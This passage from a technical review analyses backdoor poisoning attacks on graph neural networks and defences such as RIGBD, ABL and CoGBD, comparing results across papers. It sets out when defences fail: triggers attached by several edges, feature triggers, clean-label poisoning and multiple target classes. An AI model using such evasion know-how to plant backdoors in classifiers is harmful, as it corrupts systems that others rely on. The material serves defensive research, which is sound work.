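| 2 | databases | suspect | poisoned |
| 3 | databases | suspect | poisoned |
| 4 | robotics | other label; continue | clean |
| 5 | databases | suspect | poisoned |
| 6 | databases | suspect | clean |
| 7 | theory | other label; continue | clean |
| 8 | robotics | second in a row; stop | clean |
| 9 | databases | not reached | poisoned |
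| 10 | networks | not reached | clean |

The rule selects five suspects, four of them poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned nodes that the defender finds, here four out of five. Precision is the share of suspects that are poisoned, also four out of five. The paper at rank 4 cannot be poisoned in this kind of attack, because its label is not the target class. If the rule had stopped at the first label other than the target class, it would have missed the poisoned paper at rank 5.

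The rule takes in few clean nodes if the poisoned nodes all score higher than the clean ones. Once the poisoned nodes run out, the labels that follow are those of ordinary nodes. If a graph has $C$ classes of equal size and these labels are independent, the rule accepts on average

$$\frac{2C-1}{(C-1)^2}$$

clean nodes before two others in a row stop it. That is 0.36 nodes for the seven classes of Cora, 1.25 for the three classes of PubMed and 0.05 for the 40 classes of OGB-arxiv.

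If the scores of poisoned and clean nodes overlap, the rule can stop much too soon. Suppose one in ten of the high-scoring nodes is a clean node with another label, scattered at random among the poisoned ones. On average, two of these clean nodes will appear in a row after about 110 nodes, and the rule will stop. With 40 poisoned nodes on Cora, the defender would probably find them all first, but with 565 on OGB-arxiv, the rule would find only about 99. The defender therefore needs a cleaner separation of scores against a larger attack.

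### Clean graphs and two target classes

The rule always selects at least one suspect, because the top node defines the target class. On a clean graph, that node is an ordinary paper whose neighbours belong to different classes. If it is a robotics paper, the defender takes robotics as the target class and looks for more robotics papers below it in the ranking. By the formula above, the average number of suspects is about 1.4 with seven classes and 2.3 with three. Losing one or two training nodes should hardly matter, and Zhang and colleagues found that RIGBD's accuracy on graphs without an attack stayed close to an ordinary GCN's.

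The number could be higher in practice because labels near the top of the list may not be independent. A class whose papers cite many other fields will have less stable predictions than the other classes, so a long run of suspected nodes could come from that class.

The rule fails when there are two target classes. Suppose that an attacker plants one trigger for databases and another for theory, with the same number of poisoned nodes for each, and that the poisoned nodes fill the top of the list in random order. Their labels might begin databases, theory, databases, theory, theory. The rule takes databases as the target class, selects the nodes at ranks 1 and 3, and stops at rank 5. On average it selects four nodes, whether the attacker poisoned 40 or 400. It never selects a node labelled theory, so the second backdoor remains in the final model.

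Khan and colleagues planted triggers for several classes in a single graph classifier, so a defender cannot assume there is only one target class. The defender could count the labels among the highest-scoring nodes and treat each over-represented class separately, but the published rule does not do this.

### The unlearning loss

Once RIGBD has its suspects, the defender trains a new classifier. An ordinary labelled node adds the usual cross-entropy term to the loss, $-\log p_y(v)$, where $p_y(v)$ is the probability that the model gives node $v$'s label. A suspect adds the same expression with the opposite sign:

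$$+\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of the target class. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the correct label on ordinary nodes and lowers the probability of the target class on suspects. A suspect with $p_t = 0.9$ adds −0.1 to the loss, and one with $p_t = 0.01$ adds −4.6.

The loss does not specify a suspect's true class, which the defender does not know. Suppose the suspect is a robotics paper that the attacker labelled "databases". Its words and genuine citations resemble those of many correctly labelled robotics papers, so the model's prediction shifts towards robotics once the loss has ruled out databases.

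The suspected nodes keep their triggers during this training because, to unlearn the backdoor, the model must be trained on the trigger together with a penalty on the target class. Removing the trigger nodes would prevent this. Unlearning therefore still works even though RIGBD finds only the poisoned nodes and not the trigger nodes, which Yang and colleagues point out as a weakness.

Unlearning gives the model evidence that the trigger does not mean "databases", while deleting the suspected nodes only removes evidence that it does. The added evidence matters for realistic triggers such as DPGBA's, which can mislead even a clean model, and matters more when the detector has missed some poisoned nodes.

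Reversing the sign also removes the natural end point of training. On an ordinary node, the push of $1-p$ shrinks to zero as the model fits the label. On a suspect, the downward push of $1-p_t$ grows towards 1 as $p_t$ falls, and $\log p_t$ has no lower limit. The penalty therefore keeps strengthening the association long after the trigger has stopped working.

### When the detector misses most poisoned nodes

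The best evidence for the loss comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues deliberately weakened the detector by using a drop ratio of 0.1 and only two runs. The detector then found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Unlearning on those few nodes still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.86%, while deleting the same suspects and training normally left the ASR at about 80%.

The low recall is about what edge dropping should produce at these settings. At least one of two runs drops a particular trigger edge with probability

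$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

The rule that restores the edges of isolated nodes reduces this to 17% for a poisoned node with only one clean neighbour. The measured recall lies between the two figures. Losing the trigger once therefore seems enough for a node to be selected, and nodes that never lose it are missed.

Deletion fails because it leaves enough poisoned nodes in the training data to plant the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues use 565 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. With a recall of 17.4%, detection finds 98 of them and leaves 467. In Dai and colleagues' experiments on the same graph, GTA needed fewer than 467 poisoned nodes to succeed on most test nodes.

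The success of unlearning is more surprising, because training on those 467 nodes still reinforces the link between the trigger and the target class. If every node had equal weight and the model could not tell the two groups apart, the missed nodes would outweigh the caught ones by nearly five to one. The weighting of the groups probably explains why they don't. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021), an earlier defence for image classifiers, uses a very similar loss. It averages the loss over the suspects and over the remaining examples separately, then subtracts one average from the other, so the suspects together count as much as all the other training data.

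Suppose RIGBD does the same and there are 10,000 other labelled nodes, including the 467 missed ones. The missed nodes then contribute less than 5% of their group's average, and the suspects have about 21 times as much weight as they do. A small set of correct suspects is enough if the missed nodes are a small part of the remaining data.

Li and colleagues tested the limits of this approach on CIFAR-10 by isolating 1% of the training images while raising the share of poisoned images. When half of the images were poisoned, the poisoned images that were not isolated made up about half of the remaining data, yet ABL still cut the ASR from 100% to between 5% and 27% for four attacks. When 70% were poisoned, the ASR after ABL ranged from 5.02% for BadNets, an early attack with a fixed pixel pattern, to 69.36% for an attack that gives each image its own trigger.

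They also compared unlearning with other uses of the suspects, on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and 10% of the images poisoned:

| Treatment of the suspects | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 85.43% |
| Shuffle their labels | 30.23% | 83.76% |
| Discard them and fine-tune all layers | 99.12% | 83.64% |
| Discard them and retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 86.02% |
| Unlearn them (ABL) | 3.04% | 86.11% |

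The gap between discarding and unlearning is much smaller here than in the graph experiment. Li and colleagues gave the alternatives 20% of the training set as suspects, twice the number of poisoned images, so retraining could leave out most of the poison. The ABL row matches their main result, for which they isolated only 1% of the training set. If the row comes from that run, unlearning did better with a twentieth as many suspects.

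Fine-tuning the backdoored model on the remaining images hardly helped, because nothing in them contradicts what it has already learned about the trigger.

### Results on six graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested RIGBD with normal detector settings against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six graphs, including Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The attack success rate never exceeded 0.34%, and clean accuracy stayed near that of the undefended model. RIGBD was the only one of the three defences to stop all three attacks, since UGBA gets past Prune and DPGBA gets past outlier detection.

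Zhang and colleagues say that recall was always above 80%, but their results include 69.5% for GTA on Flickr. If that attack used 160 poisoned nodes, as in Pan and Chen's tests on the same graph, the detector missed about 49 of them. This matters little for the defence, since the ASR stayed below 0.34% there too and unlearning evidently works even with far worse recall. But it shows that GTA isn't always the easiest attack to detect by edge dropping, even though it is the least disguised of the three. Low precision would do a different kind of harm by making the model unlearn correct labels. Clean accuracy changed little, which suggests that few clean nodes were suspected, or at least too few to matter.

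The selection rule is harder to apply well to heterophilic graphs. The gap between the average scores of poisoned and clean nodes was much narrower on Texas than on Cora, though most poisoned nodes should still rank near the top. But individual scores vary, and on a heterophilic graph clean nodes with other labels are more likely to rank among the poisoned ones and stop the selection early. Texas is so small that an attack on it can involve only a few poisoned nodes, which makes an early stop less likely than on a large heterophilic network.

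### A near-zero ASR and genuine members of the target class

RIGBD's ASR of 0.34% on Cora is almost implausibly low. Judging by the attacks that Dai and colleagues disabled, about 16% to 18% of Cora's triggered test nodes already belong to the target class. Unless Zhang and colleagues excluded these nodes from the ASR, RIGBD's model must be misclassifying nearly all of them.

The unlearning loss could well have this effect. The poisoned node in the toy model has four clean neighbours at −1 and a trigger at +9. Training only needs to bring the trigger's contribution below +4 to disable the attack, but the loss keeps pushing. Suppose it drives the contribution down to −9. A genuine member of the target class with four neighbours at +1 then has a mean of

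$$\frac{4 \times 1 - 9}{5} = -1$$

as soon as someone attaches the trigger. The model has learned that the trigger is evidence against the target class.

This would still leave the attacker with a weaker attack, one that pushes nodes out of the target class. If the target class is "legitimate", an attacker could attach triggers to honest accounts and have the repaired model classify them as fraudulent. Clean accuracy would not reveal the problem, because those test nodes carry no triggers, and the problem would lower the ASR, making the defense look better. Measuring how many triggered members of the target class the model still classifies correctly would reveal it. Pan and Chen independently measured RIGBD's ASR on Cora at 10% to 13%, which allows for more correct classifications of these nodes, or for more successful attacks.

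### The cost of false suspects

Wrongly suspecting a clean node does harm in the same way. If the defender suspects a real databases paper, the model learns to give the databases class a low probability for papers with similar words and citations. RIGBD limits this risk because its stopping rule usually admits few clean nodes. The risk is greater when a defender flags a fixed share of the graph.

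CoGBD, the defence that Pan and Chen propose, flags 3% of all nodes using a different detector. On OGB-arxiv with 565 poisoned nodes and three trigger nodes for each, that is about 4,100 nodes, of which at most 2,260 belong to the attack. Even a perfect detector would therefore make about 45% of its accusations falsely. The flagged nodes that have labels then enter an unlearning loss with a weight for each node:

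$$\sum_{v \in V_L} (1-r_v)^a \, \ell\big(f(v),\, y_v\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{v \in V_S} r_v^{\,b} \, \ell\big(f(v),\, y_v\big)$$

$V_S$ contains the suspects, $V_L$ the other labelled nodes, and $r_v$ is a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The exponents $a$ and $b$ set how sharply the weights change with suspicion, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of unlearning. The model unlearns borderline suspects only weakly, and suspicious nodes that just missed the cut-off have less influence on ordinary training. As printed, the formula for $r_v$ gives lower scores to more unusual nodes, which contradicts the explanation beside it and is probably a sign error.

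Pan and Chen compared this loss with one that treats all suspects equally. These are the results on OGB-arxiv:

| Attack | Equal weights: ASR | Equal weights: accuracy | Individual weights: ASR | Individual weights: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.17% | 60.51% | 0.00% | 65.08% |
| UGBA | 2.23% | 63.64% | 2.88% | 65.42% |
| DPGBA | 4.38% | 63.37% | 0.06% | 65.98% |
| SPEAR | 0.28% | 63.92% | 0.00% | 67.23% |

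An undefended GCN trained on the clean graph reached 65.17% accuracy. The weights mostly help preserve accuracy, which was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower without them. They make little difference to the ASR, except against DPGBA. Even a crude unlearning loss stops the attacks once the detector has found enough of the poisoned nodes.

Stronger unlearning cut the ASR further but steadily lowered accuracy. Pan and Chen found the best balance in most cases at $\lambda = 0.1$, well below full strength. Their result is some reason to weaken the penalty in RIGBD too, especially since a weaker penalty might do less damage to triggered nodes that truly belong to the target class.

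### Voting over randomly thinned graphs

A defender could skip detection and retraining by using randomized smoothing, which classifies each node by majority vote over many copies of the graph. Each copy omits each edge with probability $\beta$, as in RIGBD's detector. Zhang, Jia and colleagues took the same kind of vote for whole-graph classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Cora dataset against the GTA attack. With $\beta = 0.5$, the attack success rate was 53.14%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 reduced it to 34.32%, but clean accuracy was then only 65.56%, compared with more than 80% without a defence.

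Pan and Chen also tested smoothing at $\beta = 0.5$. The ASRs were:

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 52.99% | 52.63% | 40.83% | 38.71% |
| UGBA | 49.30% | 50.55% | 27.43% | 27.05% |
| DPGBA | 51.73% | 64.62% | 97.31% | 47.01% |
| SPEAR | 85.61% | 87.10% | 96.78% | 83.31% |

Many of the figures for the three attacks with trigger edges are close to 50%, as expected if one edge holds the trigger and each copy keeps that edge with probability one half. The trigger is then present in most of the copies for half of the nodes. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the vote is still equally likely to go either way. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for the results on Flickr, which were 97.31% for DPGBA and only 27.43% for UGBA.

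With a higher drop ratio, the trigger should rarely decide the majority vote. At $\beta = 0.8$ with 11 copies, a single trigger edge survives in most of the copies for only about 1% of nodes. Most of the 34.32% attack success rate that remained on Cora therefore probably has other causes. About half of it could come from test nodes that already belonged to the target class, and a model that misclassifies a third of clean papers will also put some of those in the target class.

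SPEAR's feature trigger is present in every copy.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the final prediction comes from altered graphs. In Pan and Chen's tests, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points on Cora and 3 to 6 on OGB-arxiv, but hardly at all on PubMed. RIGBD avoids this loss because it removes edges only to find suspected nodes, and its final model classifies nodes with all their edges in place.

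### Isolating examples that the model learns early

ABL uses the same unlearning step as RIGBD but selects suspects by their loss during training. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks and found that the loss always fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The model learns poisoned images faster because they all contain the same simple trigger, which is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog.

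Simply picking the images with the lowest loss after a few passes does not work well, because many clean images are easy too. ABL therefore widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces the loss $\ell$ of each image with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. As long as the loss is above the threshold, training proceeds normally. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the label, so clean images tend to hover around that level.

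The same push acts on poisoned images, but its strength is $1-p$, so it weakens as the model becomes more confident. A clean image that has just passed the threshold, with a probability of 0.65, gets a push of 0.35. The model learns poisoned images faster, and one that has already jumped to 0.98 gets a push of only 0.02, which is too weak to hold it back. After 20 passes, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and unlearns them for the remaining 80 passes. Without the threshold, clean and poisoned losses overlap and the isolated set contains far more clean images.

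ABL cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69% over ten attacks. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly higher than that of the undefended models but more than four points lower than that of a model trained on clean data. ABL was least effective against attacks whose triggers blend into the image or combine features of ordinary images. The composite attack, for example, still succeeded 29.81% of the time.

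On graphs, Pan and Chen measured these ASRs with ABL:

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 31.37% | 50.68% | 0.00% | 45.19% |
| UGBA | 55.13% | 28.75% | 0.00% | 79.07% |
| DPGBA | 96.90% | 99.65% | 94.80% | 50.65% |
| SPEAR | 97.12% | 93.12% | 20.00% | 95.08% |

The two zeros on Flickr came with accuracy three to four points below the undefended model's. Elsewhere, ABL gave only partial protection against GTA and UGBA, and almost none against DPGBA on three of the four graphs. The unlearning loss works well when RIGBD or CoGBD supplies the suspected nodes, so the problem is probably how ABL selects them.

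The nodes of a graph influence one another, unlike separate images. In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned nodes converges early under both structural and feature attacks, but that this early convergence gradually spreads to nearby clean nodes. A low loss then no longer separates poisoned nodes from their clean neighbours. Homophily probably makes this harder for ABL, because in a citation graph a typical paper surrounded by others on the same topic is also easy to learn. If such papers fill the 1% of examples that ABL isolates, it unlearns ordinary examples and leaves the backdoor in place.

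## Conditions under which edge dropping misses poisoned nodes

RIGBD kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 0.5% for every attack in its main tests, but two other groups have since found it less effective. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own defence, PRAETORIAN, and measured an average ASR of 55.40% across four attacks and four graphs, compared with 85.01% for undefended models. Pan, Chen and colleagues found RIGBD almost as effective as originally reported against triggers with edges, but nearly useless against the feature trigger SPEAR.

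### Three sets of results

These are the ASRs that remained after RIGBD, for the three attacks that all three papers tested:

| Attack | Graph | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 0.00% | 9.74% | 57.69% |
| GTA | PubMed | 0.01% | 2.30% | 77.85% |
| GTA | Flickr | 0.00% | 0.00% | 44.66% |
| GTA | OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
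| UGBA | Cora | 0.01% | 13.21% | 92.53% |
| UGBA | PubMed | 0.01% | 11.76% | 95.48% |
| UGBA | Flickr | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 0.01% | 12.40% | 75.48% |
| DPGBA | PubMed | 0.03% | 1.61% | 95.88% |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 0.00% | 9.81% | 85.66% |
| DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 0.00% | 0.02% | 61.48% |

The columns average 0.01%, 5.1% and 65.1%. The overall figure of 55.40% is lower than 65.1% because it includes SBA's random triggers, whose ASR ranged from 0.00% on OGB-arxiv to 70.63% on Flickr.

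Even the ranking of defences changes between tests. GNNGuard, an older method that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 35.05% in the tests by Yang and colleagues, well below RIGBD's. However, when Zhang and colleagues ran DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard left the ASR at 94.66%, while RIGBD cut it to zero.

Both later papers propose their own defence, so both groups had a reason to want RIGBD to perform poorly. Pan and colleagues still confirmed low attack success rates for attached triggers, so the original figures are unlikely to result only from tests that favoured RIGBD.

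### Budgets, tuning and protocol

Pan and colleagues poisoned as many nodes as RIGBD's inventors did. Yang and colleagues used the same numbers on Flickr (160) and OGB-arxiv (565), but only 10 instead of 40 on Cora and 40 instead of 160 on PubMed. After RIGBD, the three attacks in the table had an average success rate of 82.5% on Cora and PubMed and 47.7% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Attacks that poison fewer nodes may therefore be harder for RIGBD to stop. But the number of poisoned nodes cannot explain GTA's 94.64% success rate on OGB-arxiv, where the other papers poisoned the same number and report 0.01% or less.

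Stronger attacks don't explain the difference in results either. Yang and colleagues tuned each attack before adding a defence, and their undefended GTA reached 93.68% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 75.34% in the original RIGBD tests. But RIGBD completely stopped a GTA of almost the same strength, 92.72%, in Pan and colleagues' tests.

It is hard to judge how well the defences were tuned. Yang and colleagues say they chose the best settings for every baseline on a validation set, without using information about the test triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy on a validation set but not the attack success rate. If they chose settings by accuracy, they would have favoured those that interfere little with the model, including its backdoor. The paper does not list the drop ratio or number of runs chosen for RIGBD.

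This re-test is stricter than the original in one respect. Its ASR excludes test nodes already in the target class, so the 55.40% includes no correct classifications.

Yang and colleagues also applied Prune and OD only during training, although a defender can use both on the test graph as well. This probably explains much of why the two defences performed poorly. With OD, GTA still had an ASR of 98.49% on Cora, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 0.04%. Filtering the test graph removes a conspicuous trigger before the model classifies the node, but filtering only the training graph leaves every test trigger attached, so any surviving backdoor still responds to it. On OGB-arxiv, both filters reduced GTA's ASR to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 62.66% to less than 39%.

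RIGBD never filters the test graph, so this protocol puts it at no disadvantage, and its poor results must come from detection or unlearning. In the re-test on PubMed, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, while the ASR stayed above 77% for three of the four attacks. In the other two papers, it lowered clean accuracy on PubMed by less than one point. If the detector had found nothing and the defender had simply trained a normal model, accuracy should hardly have changed, so it is more likely that the model unlearned ordinary nodes. Recall and precision would show whether it did, but the re-test gives neither for RIGBD.

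Results for other defences also conflict. Two of the papers agree closely on randomized smoothing against GTA on Cora, but for DPGBA on Flickr, Zhang and colleagues report 27.94% and Pan and colleagues report 97.31%. Attacks with the same name probably differ slightly between papers.

That is almost certainly true of DPGBA under Prune. Pan and colleagues measured 20.81% on Cora and 0.16% on OGB-arxiv, against the earlier 91.82% and 90.47%. The earlier figures seem to come from DPGBA with UGBA's similarity penalty added, so the newer ones probably show how the attack performs without it. They also found that on OGB-arxiv, the mean cosine similarity between a node's features and the average of its neighbours' features was 0.09 for DPGBA's trigger nodes and 0.83 for clean nodes. Unsurprisingly, Prune cut the trigger edges.

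### The collapse at ten poisoned nodes

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to RIGBD's sensitivity to attack strength. When UGBA used 40 poisoned nodes and a pruning threshold of 0.5, the ASR under RIGBD was 0.44%. With 10 poisoned nodes and a threshold of 0.1, it was 92.44%. They do not name the graph, but it is probably Cora, where their main test also used 10 poisoned nodes and gave an ASR of 92.53%.

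Two settings changed at once, so the example cannot show which one mattered. The threshold is also ambiguous. It could be the similarity below which Prune cuts edges, or the similarity that UGBA requires of its own trigger edges. In the second case, lowering it would let the generator make stronger triggers, which edge dropping should find more easily.

The paper's explanation is that a dense trigger has redundant connections, so some survive each round of edge dropping and keep the prediction steady. This weakness is real, but it doesn't explain the example, because the failure occurred with the smaller budget, and poisoning fewer nodes does not add edges to any trigger.

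Redundancy does not account for the other re-test results either. DPGBA attached its trigger by one edge on Cora and by three on OGB-arxiv, yet RIGBD did worse on Cora. Yang and colleagues describe GTA and UGBA on OGB-arxiv as attacks with a single trigger node for each poisoned node. RIGBD stopped UGBA on that dataset but failed completely against GTA.

In its inventors' experiments, RIGBD worked even when few nodes were poisoned. With 10 DPGBA triggers on Cora, Zhang and colleagues found 90% of the poisoned nodes, with a precision of 90%, and reduced the ASR from 87.82% to 0.05%. With 20 triggers on PubMed, they reduced it to 0.01%. The Cora result contradicts the re-test, where the ASR was 75.48% with the same attack, graph and number of poisoned nodes.

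RIGBD's selection rule could produce such sharp swings because it takes the target class from the single node with the highest score. Suppose one clean robotics paper scores higher than all the poisoned papers, which are labeled "databases". The rule then takes robotics as the target class and stops at once, because the next two papers in the ranking have a different label. The defender suspects only the robotics paper, and the backdoor remains intact even though the poisoned papers occupy the next ten places. If the robotics paper had ranked second, the rule would have skipped it and found the poisoned papers.

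The average over several runs would then mix near-total successes with near-total failures. The 75.48% for DPGBA on Cora is exactly four fifths of the undefended 94.35%, which would happen if RIGBD worked fully in one of the five runs and did nothing in the other four. The paper gives no results for individual runs, so this may be a coincidence.

With a smaller poisoning budget, the highest-scoring node would be more likely to be clean. If each poisoned node independently had a 10% chance of scoring higher than every clean node, the probability that at least one did would be 98.5% with 40 poisoned nodes but only 65% with 10. A chance as low as 10% would require much more overlap in scores than in the original experiments on Cora, where poisoned nodes scored about 19 times as high as low-degree clean ones.

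The detector also has to learn the backdoor before removing the trigger can change its predictions. It is a separate network without self-loops, so it may fail to learn a backdoor that the final classifier learns from the same few examples. Measuring the detector's own attack success rate (ASR) would show whether it learned the backdoor, but none of the three papers reports this.

### Several trigger edges

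Redundancy can be quantified. If $m$ edges join a trigger to the poisoned node, one run removes all of them with probability $\beta^m$. The chance that this happens at least once in $K$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - \beta^m)^K$$

The table uses the settings of RIGBD's main tests, $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$. The last column estimates a poisoned node's score on OGB-arxiv. In tests with ten runs, Zhang and colleagues measured average scores of 10.67 for poisoned nodes and 0.57 to 0.79 for clean nodes with one to three neighbours. Doubling these scores for 20 runs gives 21.3 and roughly 1.1 to 1.6. The estimates assume that the measured triggers had one edge each and that only the loss of the whole trigger changes the prediction.

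| Trigger edges | Expected runs that remove them all | Chance of at least one such run | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% | 21.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 99.7% | 10.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 93% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 72% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 47% | 1.3 |

With five trigger edges, the average poisoned node scores about the same as a clean node with few neighbours. Real scores would probably fall less steeply, because losing four of the five edges may be enough to change the prediction.

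Zhang and colleagues tested DPGBA with two trigger edges on OGB-arxiv, and RIGBD still reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. The defence failed when they replaced random dropping with the removal of one edge at a time. The weakness at four or five trigger edges is inferred from the formula rather than measured.

By the formula, 93% of nodes with triggers attached by three edges should lose their trigger at least once. The 61.48% for DPGBA on OGB-arxiv may therefore not measure the same weakness, although it looks as if it does. Unlearning worked in the original tests when the detector found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, so attaching triggers by three edges should not be enough to defeat unlearning unless the selection rule also fails.

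More runs would help only partly. The chance of removing all five edges at least once reaches 95% after 95 runs, which is practical when ten runs take 0.09 seconds on OGB-arxiv. But clean nodes' scores also grow in proportion to the number of runs, so the ratio of poisoned to clean scores stays the same. A higher drop ratio is more promising. At $\beta = 0.7$, 20 runs have a 97.5% chance of removing all five edges at least once. When Zhang and colleagues increased $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.7 in tests on DPGBA, recall rose with no loss of precision. The gain would be smaller on a sparse graph, because RIGBD restores all of a node's edges whenever a run removes them all.

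Too few connections could also be a problem, since a two-layer detector that follows RIGBD's published formula cannot use the features of a one-node trigger whose only edge leads to the poisoned node. But in the original tests against UGBA with one-node triggers, RIGBD found between 83.9% and 98.7% of the poisoned nodes on four graphs, with ASRs of at most 0.44%. The code used in those tests must therefore differ from the formula, or the triggers must have had other connections. A defence programmed from the formula alone might perform much worse.

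### Feature triggers

RIGBD's failure against feature triggers is measured, and it is the clearest of all. Pan and colleagues tested it against SPEAR, which hides the trigger in the poisoned node's own features:

| Graph | ASR without a defence | ASR with RIGBD | Clean accuracy with RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.27% | 62.28% | 83.88% |
| PubMed | 92.84% | 89.95% | 85.41% |
| Flickr | 100.00% | 99.99% | 43.53% |
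| OGB-arxiv | 96.56% | 96.61% | 66.63% |

SPEAR has no trigger edge to drop, and because the detector has no self-loops, the trigger can affect the poisoned node's own prediction only through the path to a neighbour and back. This may explain the partial success on Cora (62.28%), since dropping one edge can cut much of that path where nodes have few neighbours, and the predictions for some poisoned nodes should then change. The figure could equally be an average over good and bad runs.

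Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended model's on every graph, so a defender who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues had limited their defence to attacks that attach a trigger and change the label, so they did not claim it would stop SPEAR. But a defender seldom knows which kind of attack to expect.

### Correct labels

None of the three comparisons tested RIGBD against a clean-label attack, so the claim that it could fail against one is inferred from how the score works.

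In the toy model, suppose that four clean neighbours contribute +1 each, as they might for a genuine member of the target class, and the trigger contributes +9. The mean is 2.6 and the probability of the target class is 0.93. Without the trigger, these fall to 1 and 0.73. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions is 0.13, compared with 0.46 for the relabelled node in the earlier example. The predicted class doesn't change because the genuine neighbours also push the prediction towards the target class.

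*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks for Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) provides indirect evidence that edge dropping can miss correctly labelled poisoned nodes. In its tests of older attacks, clean neighbours dominated the predictions for these nodes, so cutting the edge to the trigger should change the predictions little.

BA-Logic might be easier for edge dropping to detect than other clean-label attacks. It trains triggers to matter more than the clean neighbours and attaches them to nodes that are hard for a clean model to classify. If edge dropping removes the trigger, little else keeps the node's prediction in the target class. Edge dropping may therefore be most likely to miss weaker clean-label attacks, whose triggers the model has barely learned.

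The closest measurement comes from PRAETORIAN, which hides one node's features at a time and records how the predictions for its neighbours change. Yang and colleagues observe that these changes are modest when a poisoned node's true label matches the target class. On Cora, with ten correctly labelled nodes and one-node DPGBA triggers, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. It combines this test with another, so the figure does not apply directly to RIGBD.

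Even if detection succeeded against a clean-label attack, unlearning the poisoned nodes would do the same kind of harm as unlearning clean nodes flagged by mistake, because every poisoned node in such an attack genuinely belongs to the target class.

### Several target classes

If the groups are equally large and mixed at random, RIGBD's selection rule finds an average of only four nodes with two target classes and 2.25 with three. These figures are inferred from the rule, and none of the three papers reports a test of RIGBD against such an attack.

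Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant backdoors for several classes in one node classifier. Without a defense, they measured attack success rates of 90.4% for DPGBA and 96.0% for UGBA, with clean accuracy at 81.8%. PRAETORIAN was the only defense they tested against this attack.

Edge dropping should still give all these poisoned nodes high scores, because the score does not depend on which class the trigger favours. The method fails only when it uses the scores to select suspects. This weakness is therefore easier to fix than the one against feature triggers, where the scores contain almost no information about which nodes are poisoned.

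### Heterophilic graphs

Graphs whose edges mostly join different classes looked like another weak point, since clean nodes there have less stable predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DPGBA and 20 poisoned nodes on three small networks of university web pages:

| Graph | ASR without a defence | ASR with RIGBD | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 100% | 0% | 90% | 95% |
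| Cornell | 93.3% | 3.3% | 70% | 100% |
| Texas | 92.9% | 3.7% | 80% | 70% |

RIGBD still worked on the heterophilic graphs Cornell and Texas, but it was less accurate than on Cora, where it found every DPGBA node without a false alarm. These graphs have fewer than 200 nodes each, so an attack with 20 poisoned nodes poisons over a tenth of the graph. The selection rule identifies poisoned nodes more easily when many of them have high scores. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well RIGBD would detect a small attack on a large heterophilic network.

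### Many triggered test nodes in one graph

All three papers measure the attack success rate (ASR) with triggers on half of the test nodes. Chen and colleagues found on heterogeneous graphs that triggering many nodes at once can raise or lower the ASR, because each trigger also affects nodes that carry other triggers.

The two-layer toy model shows how the ASR can rise. In the earlier example, the average of five first-layer values was −0.6 if one came from a triggered node and +0.2 if three did. Suppose these values belong to a node under attack and its four original neighbours, ignoring the trigger node. The attack fails if only the attacked node carries a trigger, but succeeds if two of its neighbours do too. This would count as a success in a test that triggers half of the nodes, but an attacker who targeted that node alone would fail.

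The attack success rate can fall if triggers interfere with each other. A trigger generator fits each trigger to a node's ordinary neighbourhood, which changes once the neighbours also have triggers. In a model with many classes, a neighbour's trigger may also shift the node's representation in a direction that does not help the node's own trigger.

The re-test gives some direct evidence that triggers spread their effects this way. Yang and colleagues took a model trained on a clean graph and ran it on a test graph full of triggers that they had optimised against PRAETORIAN. It classified only 66.15% of the untriggered nodes correctly. The graph was probably Cora, where models trained on clean data normally reach about 83%. Since the training data contained no poison, the triggers in the test graph must have caused the extra errors.

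The same effect may explain why their attacks lowered clean accuracy so much. With ten DPGBA-poisoned nodes on Cora, accuracy fell from 82.96% to 79.26% as the triggers grew from one node to five. The number of false labels stayed the same, so at least part of the loss probably came from larger triggers next to clean test nodes.

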